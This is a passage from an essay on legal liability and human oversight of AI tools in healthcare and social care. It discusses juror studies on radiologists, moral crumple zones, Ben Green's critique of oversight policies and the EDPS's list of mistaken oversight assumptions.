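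That incentive could reverse. If most hospitals adopt a program that reliably finds strokes, a doctor who ignores its warning may fall below the standard of care. Juries may already be moving in this direction. For *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked 2,000 American adults to judge physicians whose patients had been harmed. When the AI had recommended standard care, participants judged physicians who accepted the advice more favourably than those who rejected it. When the AI had recommended unusual care, rejecting the advice gave physicians no similar advantage.

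Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2025) found a stronger effect in *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*. Their 1,334 participants read about a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or lung cancer. In the brain bleed case, about 73% thought the radiologist had failed in their duty when the AI had found the bleed, compared with 50% when the AI had also missed it. For lung cancer, the figures were about 79% and 64%. In the brain bleed case, telling participants how often the software raised false alarms made them more lenient.

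These results give radiologists a reason to follow up findings they believe are false. If a radiologist dismisses 100 flags and is wrong about one, she spares 99 patients needless tests but may face a jury over the one she missed, with the software's correct answer on record. The experiment did not test the opposite case, in which a doctor follows a false alarm and the patient is harmed by unnecessary surgery. Participants also read short summaries without hearing expert witnesses or discussing the case as a jury. In England, a judge rather than a jury decides nearly all such claims.

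An NHS trust is normally liable for its employees' negligence, so individual staff rarely pay damages themselves, though they may still face discipline or lose their registration. Manufacturers can be liable for defective products. The EU's revised product liability rules explicitly include software and cover products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Under these rules, an injured patient does not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. The rules help much less with social care decisions, because a wrongful cut in someone's support may cause misery without an injury that the rules recognise.

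In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish worries that human operators can absorb the blame for a system's failure as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. This "moral crumple zone" protects the technology and its makers at the expense of the nearest person, whereas a car's crumple zone protects the driver. One of her examples is the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447. The autopilot disconnected after ice blocked the speed sensors, and pilots with little practice at flying manually at high altitude had to take over. Much of the public blame fell on them, although designers and airlines had contributed to their lack of practice.

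Elish draws on case histories, which show how blame can shift but not how often it does. Social work has the conditions for such a shift. Eichler reports a warning from Ada Lovelace Institute researchers that social workers may carry disproportionate risk for AI errors. If a false statement about suicide reaches a court, the social worker who approved the record is easier to identify than the manager who filled the time she needed to check it with other work, or the supplier whose software invented the statement.

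### Do oversight rules legitimise flawed tools?

Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, thinks rules requiring human oversight can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies from around the world. Some banned decisions by software alone, some required that staff be able to override the software, and others called for meaningful human involvement. Green argues from experiments that people usually cannot do what these policies expect. They follow bad advice, reject good advice and sometimes add their own biases.

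He also concludes from this that a rule requiring human review can make a flawed tool look acceptable without making it safer. Officials who believe that a human will catch the errors can justify buying a tool they would otherwise have rejected as too unreliable. When it harms someone, they can blame the person who failed to intervene.

Green would require agencies to show, before they use an algorithm, that it suits the decision, and to produce evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public could then review this justification, and a democratic body would approve or reject it. A council that wanted to allocate home care by formula would have to test whether assessors spot wrong allocations before citing their review as a safeguard.

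The EDPS's *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) reaches a similar diagnosis. The EDPS, or European Data Protection Supervisor, oversees how EU institutions handle personal data. Its paper is practical advice, not a legal interpretation, and lists assumptions about human oversight that are often wrong:

| Mistaken assumption | The EDPS's example |
|---|---|
| The system will operate only in expected conditions | A Tesla on autopilot failed to detect a white truck against a bright sky |
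| It will hand unusual cases to a human | Babylon Health's symptom checker reportedly missed serious conditions, including heart attacks |
| Automation does not influence human judgement | Radiologists' accuracy fell when AI suggested wrong mammogram ratings |
| A decision is not automated if a human supervises it | English police frequently followed a score for the risk of reoffending |
| The human has the authority to decide | Advisers on England's 2020 exam grades could not change the algorithm |
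| Humans and machines work better together | Boeing 737 MAX pilots struggled to override flight software in emergencies |

The EDPS recommends treating a system as if it were fully automated wherever staff rely heavily on its advice. This is sensible because an organisation then has to ask whether the software would be safe if nobody caught its errors. The EDPS's suggestion that systems should show confidence scores is less convincing, because software can give a wrong answer a high score.

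Green and the EDPS make a strong case against relying on human review as the only protection, but they do not show that people would be better off without a right to it. A council that no longer had to provide an override would have no new reason to test its software and might remove the override to save money. In Arkansas and Idaho, people had to go to court because nobody who assessed them could correct the result.

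Human review also works under some conditions. Allegheny's screeners recognised many underestimated scores when they could open the records behind them, and intensive care physicians stopped most of the unsafe doses. Legal duties can help create those conditions. The judges in *Montgomery* expected the duty to talk to patients to have this effect. A duty to support reviewers could give a nurse grounds to ask for time that her manager would not otherwise give her.

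Human review would still matter even if software made fewer factual errors than doctors and social workers, because patients and parents need someone who can respond to them and answer for the decision.

Legislators could keep staff's right to override AI recommendations and also require evidence that staff review works, as Green demands. Before citing staff review as a safeguard, a hospital would have to test how many of the tool's errors its staff caught and how many correct recommendations they overrode. If staff caught too few errors, the hospital would have to find another safeguard or not use the tool.

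Evidence should also be able to reduce the amount of review. Article 14 allows this because it requires oversight to match the risks and the setting. CQC's principle that AI may not replace human decision-making is less flexible. If a trial showed that software alone could clear low-risk mammograms as safely as a radiologist, a rule that still required a human reading would take radiologists' time without protecting those women from missed cancers.
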